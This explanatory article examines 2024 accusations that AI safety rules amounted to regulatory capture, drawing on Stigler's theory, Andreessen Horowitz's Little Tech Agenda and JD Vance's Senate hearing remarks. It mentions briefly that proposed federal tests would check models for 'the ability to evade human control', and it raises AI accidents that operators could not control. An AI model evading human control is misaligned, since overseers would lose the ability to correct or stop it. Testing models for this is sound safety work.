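# Regulatory capture accusations against AI safety advocates in 2024 Republican rhetoric

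## What regulatory capture means, and the AI policy fights of 2023 and 2024

In 2024 some American politicians and investors argued that laws meant to make artificial intelligence safe would mainly protect the largest AI companies from startups and open-source rivals. They included JD Vance, then a Republican senator from Ohio and from July the party's vice-presidential candidate; several other Republican senators; the venture capitalist David Sacks; and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in technology startups. Some also said that protecting the large companies was the purpose of the laws.

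Their charge was regulatory capture, the process by which a regulated industry, or part of it, bends rules or regulators to serve its own interest rather than the public's. They first accused the incumbents, meaning established technology firms and frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose models. They also accused AI safety advocates, the researchers, non-profits and campaigners who want rules against severe harm from advanced AI. A company with a product to sell has a different stake in a rule than a non-profit without one, but the two were easy to treat as one camp because some people move between the labs and the advocacy groups.

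The argument grew up around a few events over eighteen months:

- May 2023: Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, testifies before a Senate subcommittee and proposes that the government license the most capable models.
- October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI.
- February to September 2024: California legislators introduce and pass SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest models, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes it.
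- July 2024: The Republican Party adopts a platform that promises to repeal Biden's order.
- November 2024: Donald Trump wins the presidential election with Vance as his running mate.

Besides catastrophic risk, Biden's order addressed threats to civil rights, privacy and national security, according to TIME. It also promoted innovation and competition, and told federal agencies to write guidelines for AI in areas such as criminal justice and federal benefits. The capture argument concerned one part of the order, which required developers of the most powerful systems to share their safety test results with the government. For most models, this requirement applied above a compute threshold of 10^26 training operations. The order did not require anyone to get the government's permission to train or release a model. Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

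### Two directions of capture

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler gave the idea its best-known form. He rejected the view that governments regulate mainly to protect the public. As a rule, he wrote, regulation "is acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He allowed for exceptions, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, but thought them rare. Later writers attached the label "regulatory capture", which, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, appears nowhere in Stigler's article.

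The term "regulatory capture" is also used loosely. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006), a review of the research whose definition Dickinson quotes in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), gives it a broad and a narrow sense. Broadly, it is any way in which special interests influence state intervention of any kind. Narrowly, it is the process by which regulated monopolies come to manipulate the agencies that should control them. Only the broad sense fits the AI dispute, because the United States had no AI regulator to capture in 2024. The accusers feared that the labs would shape the statutes and agencies before these existed.

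In Stigler's version, an industry wants more regulation because the rules hold back its rivals. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, describe the opposite, corrosive capture, in which firms get rules weakened, left unenforced or repealed, and the public loses protection it would have been better off keeping. One of their examples is a series of rulings in the 1990s and early 2000s in which federal banking regulators freed national banks and thrifts from state mortgage laws. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter judge that industry pressure to shrink regulation is "probably now considerably more common" than pressure to expand it. They offer no count, but there is a sensible reason behind this judgement. Lower costs help every firm in an industry, whereas a barrier to entry helps some and hurts others, so a campaign for deregulation is easier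 to organise.

Large technology companies did push in that direction on AI. TIME reported that NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, welcomed the Republican platform's promise to repeal Biden's order. Its vice president, Carl Szabo, complained that the order put complex burdens "on small businesses and innovators trying to enter the marketplace", so a group representing incumbents was objecting on behalf of their potential competitors. The statement weakens the claim that Big Tech as a whole was behind the order. It doesn't refute the capture charge, since OpenAI or Anthropic may have wanted what Google did not. Nor does it prove corrosive capture, which would require showing that repeal harmed the public.

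### How a rule can help the firm it binds

Stigler asked why a powerful industry would seek regulation when it could seek cash from the government. His answer was that a subsidy attracts new firms, which shrink each recipient's share, while an industry that controls entry keeps the gains for itself. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk carrier to start up between its creation in 1938 and the time Stigler wrote. In interstate trucking, firms were filing more than 5,000 applications a year for new certificates while the number of licensed carriers kept falling.

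In the AI debate, licensing means that a developer needs government permission before training or releasing certain models. The idea alarmed startups and their investors because, as the airline case shows, a regulator with the power to refuse permission can keep out every new entrant, however well funded.

Compliance costs work more gradually. Suppose, hypothetically, that testing, documentation and lawyers cost every AI developer $2 million a year, whatever its size. That is 0.02 percent of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue, and 20 percent for a startup with $10 million. The large company pays too, so it benefits only if the business it keeps because rivals have left or never started is worth more than the $2 million.

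Some real regulations have had roughly this effect. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) relays two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman, who developed Stigler's theory. Proving to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is safe and effective costs so much that established firms manage it far better than small innovators do. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010, meant to make banks safer, led many smaller banks to leave the business. Peltzman argues that such rules can harm competition even where they do good on balance. Dickinson, who argues against new AI statutes in general, gives an example from California. In its own assessment of the regulations under its 2018 privacy act, the state expected small firms to bear a disproportionate share of the costs. Dickinson adds that the act did expand users' rights and that this outcome didn't require anyone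 to act in bad faith.

Politics can also lead to rules that favor small firms. When the government allocated oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refiners got quotas worth 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest got 3.8 percent. Stigler regarded this as typical, because small firms have more influence with legislators than they do in a market. A compute threshold can also favor small firms. If a duty applies only to developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations, the large company pays the $2 million and the startup pays nothing, which reverses the result of the calculation above.

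That holds only while the startup stays below the threshold. Ball (2025) observes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that the frontier moves quickly, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models over time and eventually reaches smaller firms that may be unable to comply. This is a good objection to a fixed threshold but a weaker one to a threshold that rises with the frontier. Ball sees other problems with a rising threshold, because developers now update their models almost weekly and newer training methods have produced frontier models that the older thresholds would have missed.

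### Effect, intent and instrument

The smaller firms Ball described would suffer even if nobody intended it. Political speech in 2024 often obscured this by treating three claims as one: that safety rules would help incumbents, that the labs supported the rules for that reason, and that safety advocates were the labs' tools or at least their allies. Each claim needs different evidence, and any of them can be true while the others are false.

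Stigler himself licensed the step from effect to intent. In a passage that Carpenter and Moss quote, he held that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects". They reject this, and cite the economist Roger Noll for the reason. Every regulation moves income from someone to someone else, so a search for winners is practically bound to succeed. Their own definition of capture requires "the intent and action of the industry itself", and they set out what an accuser should show:

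- an account of the public interest definite enough that someone could prove it wrong
- a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's
- deliberate action by the industry that could plausibly have caused a good part of the shift.

Neither a motive nor a benefit alone meets this standard, and the history of the subject gives some reason to be this strict. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission declined to widen the broadcast band, and scholars later explained the decision as a favour to established stations that wanted no new competitors. David Moss and Jonathan Decker re-examined the record and found that listeners and radio manufacturers had also backed the decision. Wallach notes in the review *What Is Regulatory Capture?* that the broadcasters themselves were split, and that some of them were the strongest supporters of expansion.

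Wallach also calls the definition exceptionally demanding, with some justification. Carpenter and Moss concede that it may lead them to miss real capture, and that the proof of intent is incomplete even for the Civil Aeronautics Board, their best American candidate. An accusation that fails their test is therefore unproven but could still be true.

The text of a rule sometimes shows whose interests shaped it. Stigler studied the weight limits that American states put on trucks in the early 1930s, when railroads were losing freight to them. Limits on four-wheel trucks were looser where the roads were better, which fits a concern about road damage. They were also looser where farmers owned more trucks, and where rail hauls were long, so that trucks threatened the railroads less. The limits therefore reflected both public and private interests. But concern about road damage can't explain why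 Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on a truck that served one railroad station and only 7,000 pounds on a truck that served two or more and so competed with the train. Comparable evidence for AI would be a provision that burdens the labs' rivals and does nothing for safety, together with a record of the labs asking for it.

Even proof of a company's intent would not settle the claim about advocates. In the 1990s the FDA tried to regulate cigarettes over the tobacco industry's opposition. In the following decade Philip Morris lobbied aggressively for FDA regulation, and Wallach finds it easy to believe that the company mainly wanted to make the market inhospitable to new competitors. Even if he is right, the health officials who had sought the same power years earlier were not working for Philip Morris. Economists call such pairings "bootleggers and Baptists", after Bruce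 Yandle's account of how regulation wins when some people support a rule for commercial reasons and others support it for moral reasons.

An accuser needs more than agreement on a bill to call the moral party an instrument of the company. Evidence that the company paid for the party's positions or directed its work would count, as would control of information. An article in ProMarket lists such control among the main routes of undue influence, under Cass Sunstein's term "epistemological capture", alongside the use of money that Stigler described. If legislators learned about AI risk only from people whom the labs paid or selected, the labs could steer policy without openly asking for anything.

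AI safety advocates could also be accused of capturing regulation for their own ends. Carpenter and Moss accept that activists who value safety more than the public does could do this with no company behind them. This accusation treats the advocates as the ones in charge, which is hard to reconcile with calling them the labs' tools.

Proof of capture would not by itself settle whether to drop a rule. Carpenter and Moss call capture strong when a rule's cost and the further loss from capture together outweigh its benefit, leaving the public worse off than with no regulation. They call it weak when the rule still does some net good. The benefit of AI safety rules depends on how likely severe harms are and how far testing or reporting would reduce them. People who had studied these questions disagreed widely on both.

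Wallach describes how capture theory spread beyond universities in the 1970s and gave politicians as far apart as Ted Kennedy and Ronald Reagan a shared case for deregulating airlines, trucking and long-distance telephone calls. He thinks the results were plainly good for the public. He also thinks the theory appeals to people partly because they can use it to accuse opponents of bad faith in the tone of neutral social science, without having to show why the policy itself fails the public. He suspects Carpenter and Moss of wanting the same advantage in arguing for more regulation. In the AI debate, a politician could use the capture argument to dismiss a safety-testing requirement as a favour to OpenAI without saying whether the danger was real.

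## The venture capitalists' case: Andreessen Horowitz and the Little Tech Agenda

Investors were making the regulatory capture argument about AI a year before Republicans campaigned on it. Marc Andreessen set it out in June 2023, using a theory from the economist Bruce Yandle.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1976 Yandle joined the federal Council on Wage and Price Stability, where he reviewed other agencies' proposed rules. He expected to teach the regulators some basic economics. Yandle (1983) recalled in *Bootleggers and Baptists* that many of them already knew it, and that some industry representatives feared he would get rid of costly rules.

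Yandle concluded that companies and workers often want regulation because it can protect them from competition, new technology and losses. His example was the law that closes bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support it because they object to drinking, and bootleggers support it because it closes their legal competitors. Regulators are content too, since the law is easy to administer. He thought such coalitions did best when the public had a serious concern, as it did about alcohol, and the remedy also moved money to an organized group. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, he called the theory "perhaps novel but crude", though by then other scholars had used it to explain subjects as different as antitrust and the NAFTA trade agreement.

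*Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) applied the "Baptists and bootleggers" theory to AI a few weeks after Sam Altman proposed licensing in Senate testimony. Andreessen's Baptists sincerely believe that AI threatens human existence. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" that startups and open-source developers could not challenge. He expected the bootleggers to win because he thought they were cynical and the Baptists were naive.

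Andreessen's evidence was the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Reformers had wanted to break up the "too big to fail" banks, and Congress passed a law that supposedly met their demand, yet the same banks later grew much larger. Peltzman's point about small banks leaving the business gives this some support. Andreessen also claimed that the big banks had co-opted the law, but he named no provision they had asked for. He inferred what the banks intended from how they fared, a step that Carpenter and Moss reject in Stigler's work.

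Andreessen also changed Yandle's theory. In Yandle's example of Sunday closing laws, the bars do close, so both the Baptists and the bootleggers get what they want. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists end up "wondering where their drive for social improvement went so wrong". To show that this applies to AI, he would have to show both that safety rules help the labs and that they fail to make anyone safer. A testing requirement, for example, could burden OpenAI's rivals and still alert the government to a dangerous model.

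The essay then reclassifies many of the Baptists as bootleggers. Andreessen wrote that AI safety experts, ethicists and risk researchers "are paid to be doomers", and that anyone who receives a salary or grant for spreading AI panic is probably a bootlegger. This doesn't fit his own definition, under which bootleggers profit from rules that insulate them from competitors. A university researcher sells no AI model and has no startup rivals to shut out. If being paid to hold a view were enough, the staff of a venture capital firm would also be bootleggers. When the writer Alan Jacobs annotated the essay, he followed its link for academics "paid to attack AI" and found a Stanford project that had reported many benefits of the technology along with some concerns.

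Andreessen saw the limits of arguing from motive. He allowed that the Baptists might be right and still serve as cover for the bootleggers, and he wrote that their arguments deserved an answer "on their merits". In the case of the Sunday law, whether drinking harmed families did not depend on who sold the whiskey. The bootleggers' support was relevant to whether the law would work, because customers who could buy from them on Sunday would go on drinking. An AI law could fail in a similar way if it bound American labs and their users moved to models from elsewhere. That would be a reason to redesign the law or drop it, but it would not be evidence about how dangerous the models were.

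Andreessen argued that AI is code that people own and control, and that it cannot want to kill anyone because it is not alive. He also asked what testable hypothesis believers in catastrophe could offer and how anyone would know that danger was near. The second argument is stronger, since a regulator needs some way to tell a dangerous model from a harmless one. The first proves little, because software can work against a person without being alive, as a chess program does when it plays a human opponent.

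Some severe dangers don't require an AI system with aims of its own. Andreessen agreed that AI would help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. He thought existing criminal law covered every bad use anyone had proposed, and he wanted governments and companies to use AI to defend against such attacks. He and the safety advocates disagreed mainly about how to address misuse.

His proposals were also less hostile to large companies than talk of cartels might suggest. He wanted to let big AI companies build "as fast and aggressively as they can", but without government protection from competitors. He wanted startups to have the same freedom, without government assistance, and open-source AI to face no regulatory barriers.

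People who oppose regulation can form the same kind of coalition. A 2018 paper, *Bootleggers & Baptists*, applied Yandle's theory to deregulation as well. A programmer may defend open models because she believes in free access to knowledge, and she isn't wrong just because an investor defends them to protect his startups, which depend on them.

### Bill Gurley and the threat from open source

Bill Gurley, a general partner at Benchmark Capital who had invested in Uber and Zillow, made the case from his own experience in a September 2023 talk at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles, an event tied to the podcast that David Sacks co-hosts. He titled the talk "2,851 Miles", after the distance between Silicon Valley and Washington. According to *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI* (Mollman, 2023), he quoted Stigler and had the audience shout, "Regulation is the friend of the incumbent!"

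One of his examples was Tropos Networks, a Benchmark investment whose wireless technology could provide free wi-fi across a city center. Gurley said hundreds of mayors were excited about it. Then lobbyists for Verizon and Comcast pushed bills through the Pennsylvania legislature to protect the two companies from such competitors, and similar rules spread to other states. This account comes from an investor in the company that lost, but it is a better example of capture than Andreessen's banks because Gurley could name the companies, the kind of rule they wanted and the legislature that passed it.

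He had less evidence on AI. He showed a headline about Altman urging the Senate to regulate, and accused the incumbents of "spreading a negative open-source message" to the government because open source was their biggest threat. A startup that can download a capable model does not have to pay OpenAI for access or spend heavily on training its own. Restrictions on releasing such models would therefore protect the companies that sell access to closed ones.

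Some evidence suggested a commercial motive. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge in March 2023 that open-sourcing very powerful AI was unwise because people could do great harm with it. In the same interview, which Mollman quotes, he said that "the safety side is not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". He was explaining why OpenAI kept its own models closed, so the remark does not show that the company wanted the government to stop others from releasing theirs. Altman told lawmakers in May that he didn't want to slow down startups or open-source efforts, but added: "We still need them to comply with things."

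Gurley finished by crediting Silicon Valley's success to its distance from Washington. The entrepreneur Steve Blank replied in *Even the Smartest VCs Sometimes Get it Wrong* (2023) that this was poor advice for startups entering a regulated market. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz also came to think that startups had stayed away from Washington for too long.

### The Little Tech Agenda

Andreessen and Horowitz published *The Little Tech Agenda* in July 2024, using "Little Tech" to mean technology startups, as opposed to the Big Tech incumbents. They called bad government policy the greatest threat to startups and promised to support or oppose politicians of either party based on how they treated startups.

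"The Little Tech Agenda" argues that American economic and military power depends on technology, and that startups lead its development. Startups have to compete with incumbents that have more money, better-known brands, existing customers and possibly influence over the government. In the paper's account, most incumbents were once startups themselves, but once dominant they try to "pull the rope ladder up behind them" by seeking laws and regulations that protect their position and eventually shut out new companies.

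With fewer challengers, the argument continues, incumbents have less reason to improve. Innovation slows, then productivity and economic growth, and politics becomes a fight over a fixed amount of wealth. Andreessen and Horowitz pointed out that productivity growth was lower than before the 1970s, despite computers and the internet, and they described high prices in health care, education and housing as "sure signs of regulatory capture".

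This is a persuasive description of what successful companies have reason to do, and it has the advantage of not assuming that anyone is unusually immoral. The economic evidence is weaker. Slow productivity growth can have many causes. High house prices may well come from restrictions on building, but those restrictions often benefit existing homeowners rather than a dominant company.

The Agenda goes on to list six ways in which the government had become hostile to startups:

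- Agencies were using investigations, prosecutions and threats against new industries such as blockchain.
- Agencies were getting permission to do the same to AI.
- Agencies were pressing banks to cut off startups and founders they disliked.
- Agencies were blocking large companies from buying startups.
- Federal purchasing favored large incumbents, especially in defense and intelligence.
- The government was proposing a tax on unrealized capital gains, which are increases in the value of assets that the owner has not sold.

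The only complaint about AI is one sentence about harassment by agencies, which doesn't accuse any incumbent of writing the rules. The document mentions no AI lab or AI safety group. OpenAI would have been an obvious example of the rope ladder, since Elon Musk says that he and others founded it in 2015 as a counterweight to Google, and by 2023 its chief executive was asking for regulation. The document otherwise mentions AI only as an opportunity to rebuild American manufacturing and develop new weapons systems.

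The complaint about acquisitions also fits poorly with the theory. When an agency stops a dominant company from buying a startup, it restrains the incumbent and keeps a possible rival independent. Investors can reasonably answer that fewer people would fund startups if they could not hope to sell them, but this defense of acquisitions shows that a policy can be good for startup investors without weakening Big Tech.

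### Open models and the rule "regulate use, not development"

The firm made its specific case about AI elsewhere. Andreessen and other investors had signed a statement supporting Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, on the grounds that openness would bring "visibility, scrutiny and trust". In a 2024 article for The Information, Jai Ramaswamy, the chief legal officer of Andreessen Horowitz, accused Big Tech of trying to restrict open-source AI. He wrote that major incumbents had used Senate forums in late 2023 to argue for licensing and a framework that would largely cut out competitors.

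Ramaswamy's charge is more specific than anything in the Agenda, because it identifies a request and the occasion for it. But the dispute over open models doesn't fit a division between Little Tech and Big Tech very well. Meta, one of the largest technology companies in the world, had released the model that Andreessen was defending.

The labs' position on open models has also been more complicated than support for a ban. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on the chips and techniques that help China build powerful open-weight models, but did not support a blanket ban.

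Andreessen Horowitz proposed regulating how people use AI and leaving its development largely alone. Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, gives the fullest explanation in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025). He compares AI to a hammer. The law punishes people who attack others with hammers, but legislators have not created a separate regime for how companies make hammers. He makes the same point about the internet, where the law holds websites and users responsible for what they do but puts no such burdens on the protocols that carry web pages and email.

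Suppose a man uses an open-weight model to write thousands of emails posing as a bank and asking for passwords. Under the firm's rule, prosecutors would charge him with fraud, as they would if he had written the emails himself, and the developer would have no additional duty. Under a rule on development, every company whose model could write such emails might have to assess the risk of fraud before releasing it. a16z's *A guide to crafting a liability regime* calls this second approach "a bank shot", after the billiards shot that bounces off the cushion to reach its target.

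The rule also addresses the problem of capture. Perault said in the Technology Policy Institute's *Little Tech, Big Challenges* that compliance takes a larger share of a small company's engineers and salespeople away from their work. A fraud law applies to the person who commits the fraud, so it places no such burden on a startup whose customers obey the law.

This argument is strong for fraud. The harm is familiar, victims can report it, and the threat of prison deters at least some offenders. The argument is weaker for harms that no court could repair. If someone used a model to help make a biological weapon, a prosecution would come after people had died. The developer might have been the only party able to prevent the attack, and the developer of an open-weight model cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. An accident caused by an AI system that its operators could not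 control might involve no criminal.

The hammer is a convenient comparison for the same reason. Hammers do limited damage, and everyone understands what they can do. Governments regulate some other products before anyone can misuse them, as the FDA does with new drugs, so the historical rule is less general than Perault suggests. The example does not settle what to do about AI, because Peltzman's complaint about the cost to small drug companies applies here too.

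Martin Casado, a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, responded to the worry about catastrophes by proposing that new policy should address only "marginal risk", the risk that AI adds to that of existing computer systems (Casado, 2024, *a16z partner Martin Casado*). Internet worms were such a risk when they first appeared, because they exposed countries that relied on computers to new kinds of attack. In December 2024, Casado thought that discussion of AI's marginal risks still consisted of research questions and hypotheticals. He argued that acting on them would waste effort and that excessive rules could enable regulatory capture.

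He pointed to two false alarms. People had called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, but much more powerful models had since been in use for years with little effect on security threats. Others had warned that deepfakes would distort the 2024 presidential election, but he knew of no meaningful case. These examples are good reasons to distrust confident predictions, but they are poor evidence about later models, because safety advocates expected the danger they worried about to grow with capability.

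Casado's standard also supports some of the rules the firm opposed. Someone has to test a model to learn whether it adds to the risk of a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and governments cannot act on the results unless they see them. The reporting requirement in Biden's order would have supplied this kind of evidence. A lack of evidence is not by itself a reason to oppose collecting it, though Casado could still object to the cost of the tests or to what officials might do with the results.

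The firm later accepted part of this. In a16z's September 2025 podcast *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, Perault and Collin McCune, the firm's head of government affairs, spent a segment on the rule "and its misinterpretation". a16z's later *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* still puts punishing harmful uses first, but it also suggests that a federal office test models for dangerous capabilities, including help with chemical and biological attacks and "the ability to evade human control". In 2023, Andreessen had called the idea that AI would develop a mind of its own and try to kill people "a superstitious handwave".

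The plan would also require developers of base models, the general models that other products run on, to disclose basic facts such as who built a model, when its training data ends and what it is for. Less powerful models would be exempt. This duty is much lighter than a safety assessment, but it still falls on developers, and the exemption protects startups the way a compute threshold does.

### The endorsement of Trump

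On 16 July 2024, eleven days after publishing the Agenda, Horowitz and Andreessen released a podcast about it, *Trump Vs. Biden* (2024), in which they backed Donald Trump for president. Fortune quoted Horowitz as saying, "For Little Tech, we think Donald Trump is actually the right choice." *Andreessen Horowitz founders the latest to stake Trump* (Chapman and Allison, 2024) cites a person familiar with the two men's plans as saying that both planned to donate to the campaign.

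They gave three main reasons, of which tax mattered most to Andreessen. The Biden administration had proposed a 25 percent annual tax on unrealized gains for people with more than $100 million. A founder can pass that threshold on paper when investors value her company highly, even though she has received no cash. Andreessen called the proposal "the final straw" and said that she would have to keep selling parts of the company to pay the tax, that people would go to work for Google instead, and that venture capital would end.

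AI was the second reason. Andreessen said that Biden's executive order would create "an OPEC of AI". He left open whether the administration intended this, asking, "Is this ignorance or is this malevolence?" The comparison does not fit, because the oil-exporting countries in OPEC limit how much oil they sell, whereas the order required reports and set no limit on training. The warning was more plausible as a prediction, since a government that collects reports on models could later require developers to get permission, and Altman had already proposed licensing.

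Andreessen also said the two men had warned the White House that regulating the technology itself could mean banning kinds of mathematics. He said officials replied that the government had made whole areas of physics secret in the nuclear era and could do the same to mathematics for AI. The founders are the only source for this exchange in Fortune's report.

The third reason was cryptocurrency, in which the firm had invested heavily. The founders accused the Securities and Exchange Commission of trying to crush the industry through case-by-case enforcement without clear legal authority. Trump had taken the opposite position on crypto and had promised to repeal the AI order. The founders did not discuss JD Vance, whom Trump had chosen as his running mate the day before, although Vance's hostility to Big Tech had already pleased some people in the startup world.

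## JD Vance's case: safety rules as protection for Big Tech

Vance had made the capture argument at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on data privacy on 11 July 2024, four days before Trump picked him as his running mate. The committee's chair, Maria Cantwell, hoped to advance a privacy bill before the August recess. Axios' *Senate Commerce tries to boost AI and privacy before August* (2024) described slim attendance and a scattered agenda, with some senators speaking by video from their offices. Vance spent most of his few minutes on AI.

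### The exchange with Morgan Reed

Vance began by granting that AI was dangerous in some ways. For example, he said more believable chatbots could help predators prey on children, according to the official record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *The Need to Protect Americans' Privacy and the AI Accelerant* (2025). But he worried that this "legitimate concern" was justifying "preemptive over regulation attempts" that would "entrench the tech incumbents that we already have" and make it harder for new companies to enter the market.

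Vance said that the chief executives of larger technology companies with "advantaged positions in AI" very often talked about "the terrible safety dangers of this new technology" and urged Congress to regulate quickly. He feared that if Congress acted "under duress from the current incumbents", it would benefit those companies and not the American consumer.

Vance claimed that hasty rules would help incumbents, and he hinted that this was why their chief executives wanted the rules. His description fits Sam Altman's testimony of May 2023, but he didn't name Altman or any company, safety group or bill, including the California bill that legislators were then debating. He did not say that safety researchers worked for the companies or that anyone had invented the danger.

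Vance put the question to Morgan Reed, president of ACT | The App Association, a trade group that represented small software businesses at the hearing. Reed said he agreed completely, but his explanation was milder than Vance's. He called preparing for new rules "the normal behavior of any company that has significant compliance resources", since large companies face "billion and trillion dollar risks". A company can prepare this way without wanting the rules to ruin its rivals, and Reed gave no example of an AI company asking for a rule that would hurt ACT's members.

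He then turned to how small businesses use AI. A shop owner could have it read three years of bookkeeping to find out whether she was buying the wrong stock or paying her suppliers late. He also asked Congress to be careful about a blanket ban on drawing inferences from sensitive data, because health programs in a state like Ohio need AI to work out who lacks food or telemedicine. He said Congress should look at actual harms. These points about using AI are reasonable, but they have little to do with safety tests for the companies that train the largest models. Such tests would affect the shop owner only if they made the model behind her bookkeeping software more expensive or kept it off the market.

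Reed gave better evidence earlier in the hearing, when he discussed privacy. About nineteen states had passed their own privacy laws. A business in Kansas, which had none, might serve customers from two neighboring states that did, and would have to handle each customer's data according to where the customer lived. Reed called this "soul crushing" for a small business and much easier for a multinational. This is a real example of the compliance-cost mechanism, from someone who represents the firms that bear those costs. Yet he proposed a comprehensive federal privacy law, because one set of rules would be cheaper for his members than many. When Vance asked who had done data privacy well, Reed recommended the model used by Virginia and five other states.

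Just before Vance spoke, Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, had told the committee nearly the opposite of what he claimed. When Senator Amy Klobuchar asked her about making companies disclose their training data, Kak said some Big Tech companies were arguing in policy briefs that the training stage was irrelevant and that regulators should look only at outputs, a position "very clearly in service of their interests alone". She wanted testing throughout a product's life, with public bodies choosing the measures so that companies could not evaluate themselves.

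Kak described what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which companies work to keep rules weak. The position she attributed to Big Tech is close to the one Andreessen Horowitz recommends on behalf of startups. She named no company or brief either, so no one could tell from the hearing who was right. Both could be right, since a chief executive may call for regulation in general while his lobbyists resist each specific duty.

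People who retold Vance's remarks made them stronger. GZERO Media's *Vance offers AI contradictions* reported that he had called the companies' focus on existential risk a lobbying tactic. Nicholas Welch, an editor at the newsletter ChinaTalk, took him to mean that AI companies were talking up "catastrophic risks" to secure "cushy regulations". At the hearing, Vance mentioned neither existential nor catastrophic risk. The only danger he described was to children, and he did not say whether he took threats such as biological weapons seriously.

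After Trump announced Vance as his running mate, VentureBeat found several supporters of open-source AI celebrating on X. Bindu Reddy, the chief executive of Abacus AI, wrote that Vance "NAILS IT!" and that the answer was of course open source. Another user credited Vance with the sentence "The solution is open source", but VentureBeat could not find those words in the hearing transcript, and they do not appear in his remarks in the official record.

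### Google, political bias and open models

Vance favored open-source AI, and his quarrel with Google suggests that competition was not his only reason. In 2021 he filed a brief supporting a lawsuit by Ohio's attorney general that sought to have Google declared a public utility, according to Roll Call's *Once a tech investor, Vance is now Big Tech critic*. He later called for breaking up the company. On Fox News in March 2024 he called it "one of the most dangerous companies in the world" and accused it of forcing left-wing bias on the country. He had also compared social media companies that removed posts about vaccines and elections to a telephone company that cut off customers for their politics.

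Open models offer an answer to that complaint. If most people use one company's chatbot, that company's decisions about what counts as accurate or offensive affect all of them. A developer who can download a model can retrain it to make those decisions differently and release the new version. Someone who shares Vance's view of Google would therefore see a restriction on open models as a political threat as well as a commercial one, because it would leave a few companies in charge of what chatbots tell people.

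But a developer who can change a model's politics can also remove its safeguards. That matters for the danger Vance raised at the hearing, the use of chatbots to groom children. A company can block a user who tries this on a chatbot it runs, but it cannot stop him if he runs its open-weight model on his own computer. Vance did not weigh this risk against the benefit at the hearing, though he may have thought the benefit worth it.

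*J.D. Vance, the Tech Oligarchs' Populist* (Wright, 2024) raised a different objection. Vance said leaving AI alone would help America compete with China, yet Chinese developers were copying the open models whose unrestricted release he supported. This is awkward for Vance because, by Welch's account, he treats China as the biggest threat to the United States and judges almost every other foreign policy question by it. The usual reply is that other countries will release open models anyway and that Americans should prefer the world to build on American ones. That may be right, but it concerns national power and does not depend on whether incumbents have captured regulators.

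### Tough on Big Tech, light on AI

In February 2024, Vance praised Lina Khan, Biden's chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), at an antitrust event hosted by Bloomberg and the startup accelerator Y Combinator. He called her "the best person within the Biden administration", Roll Call reported. Under Khan, the FTC had sued Amazon for antitrust violations. Most of Vance's Republican colleagues had railed against her and sided with business, according to Axios.

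Reporters had trouble reconciling this with his remarks on AI. Wright cites Cecilia Kang of the New York Times, who found Vance passionate about "reining in Big Tech" and strongly skeptical of regulating AI. The Times called this combination an "apparent contradiction". When GZERO asked Jon Lieber of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, to sum up Vance's views, he replied, "What do you get when you cross a tech bro with a luddite?"

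Vance's positions can be read as consistent. An antitrust suit against Google restrains Google without costing startups anything, while a testing requirement for every AI developer costs a startup more, in proportion to its size, than it costs Google. A politician who mainly wants to keep any company from becoming too powerful can therefore support the suit and oppose the requirement. Lieber himself described Vance as fundamentally opposed to centralized power. Welch, who thought the newspapers were confused only because they never talked to conservatives about AI, argued that Vance saw the Chinese Communist Party and Big Tech as essentially the same in many ways.

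Vance's career is consistent with this argument. Third Way's *Who Has JD Vance's Ear on AI and Should We Be Concerned?* (2024), a memo from a center-left think tank, traces his outlook to Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir. Vance met Thiel in 2011 at Yale, where Thiel was giving a talk on technological stagnation, and later worked for his firm Mithril Capital. Thiel believes that important inventions come from new companies and that large ones are too worried about public opinion to produce them. Vance then founded his own venture capital firm, Narya Capital, with backing from Thiel and Marc Andreessen. Narya's founders also invested in Rumble, a video site that competes with Google's YouTube.

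Third Way finds this worldview coherent but also self-serving, since venture capitalists make their money by investing in startups. That suspicion is fair, but it does not explain everything Vance said. Minutes before Vance questioned him, Reed had called the FTC's proposed rule on mergers "terrible" and complained that it in effect capped a startup's success at $119 million. The rule concerned what companies must report before a merger and did not forbid larger sales. Andreessen and Horowitz had complained the same month about agencies that stopped large companies from buying startups. Vance's praise for Khan therefore put him at odds, on acquisitions, with the investors he was supposedly helping. His relationship with incumbents wasn't entirely hostile either, since Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, had also invested in Narya.

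A letter Vance wrote in May 2023 is further evidence that he disliked corporate influence in general. The technology industry wanted trade agreements to guarantee the free flow of data across borders, and he objected to companies using treaties to "enshrine favorable policy". He and other critics feared that companies would move Americans' data abroad and escape future regulation. He was accusing the industry of trying to avoid rules, but when he discussed AI a year later, he warned only about companies that asked for them.

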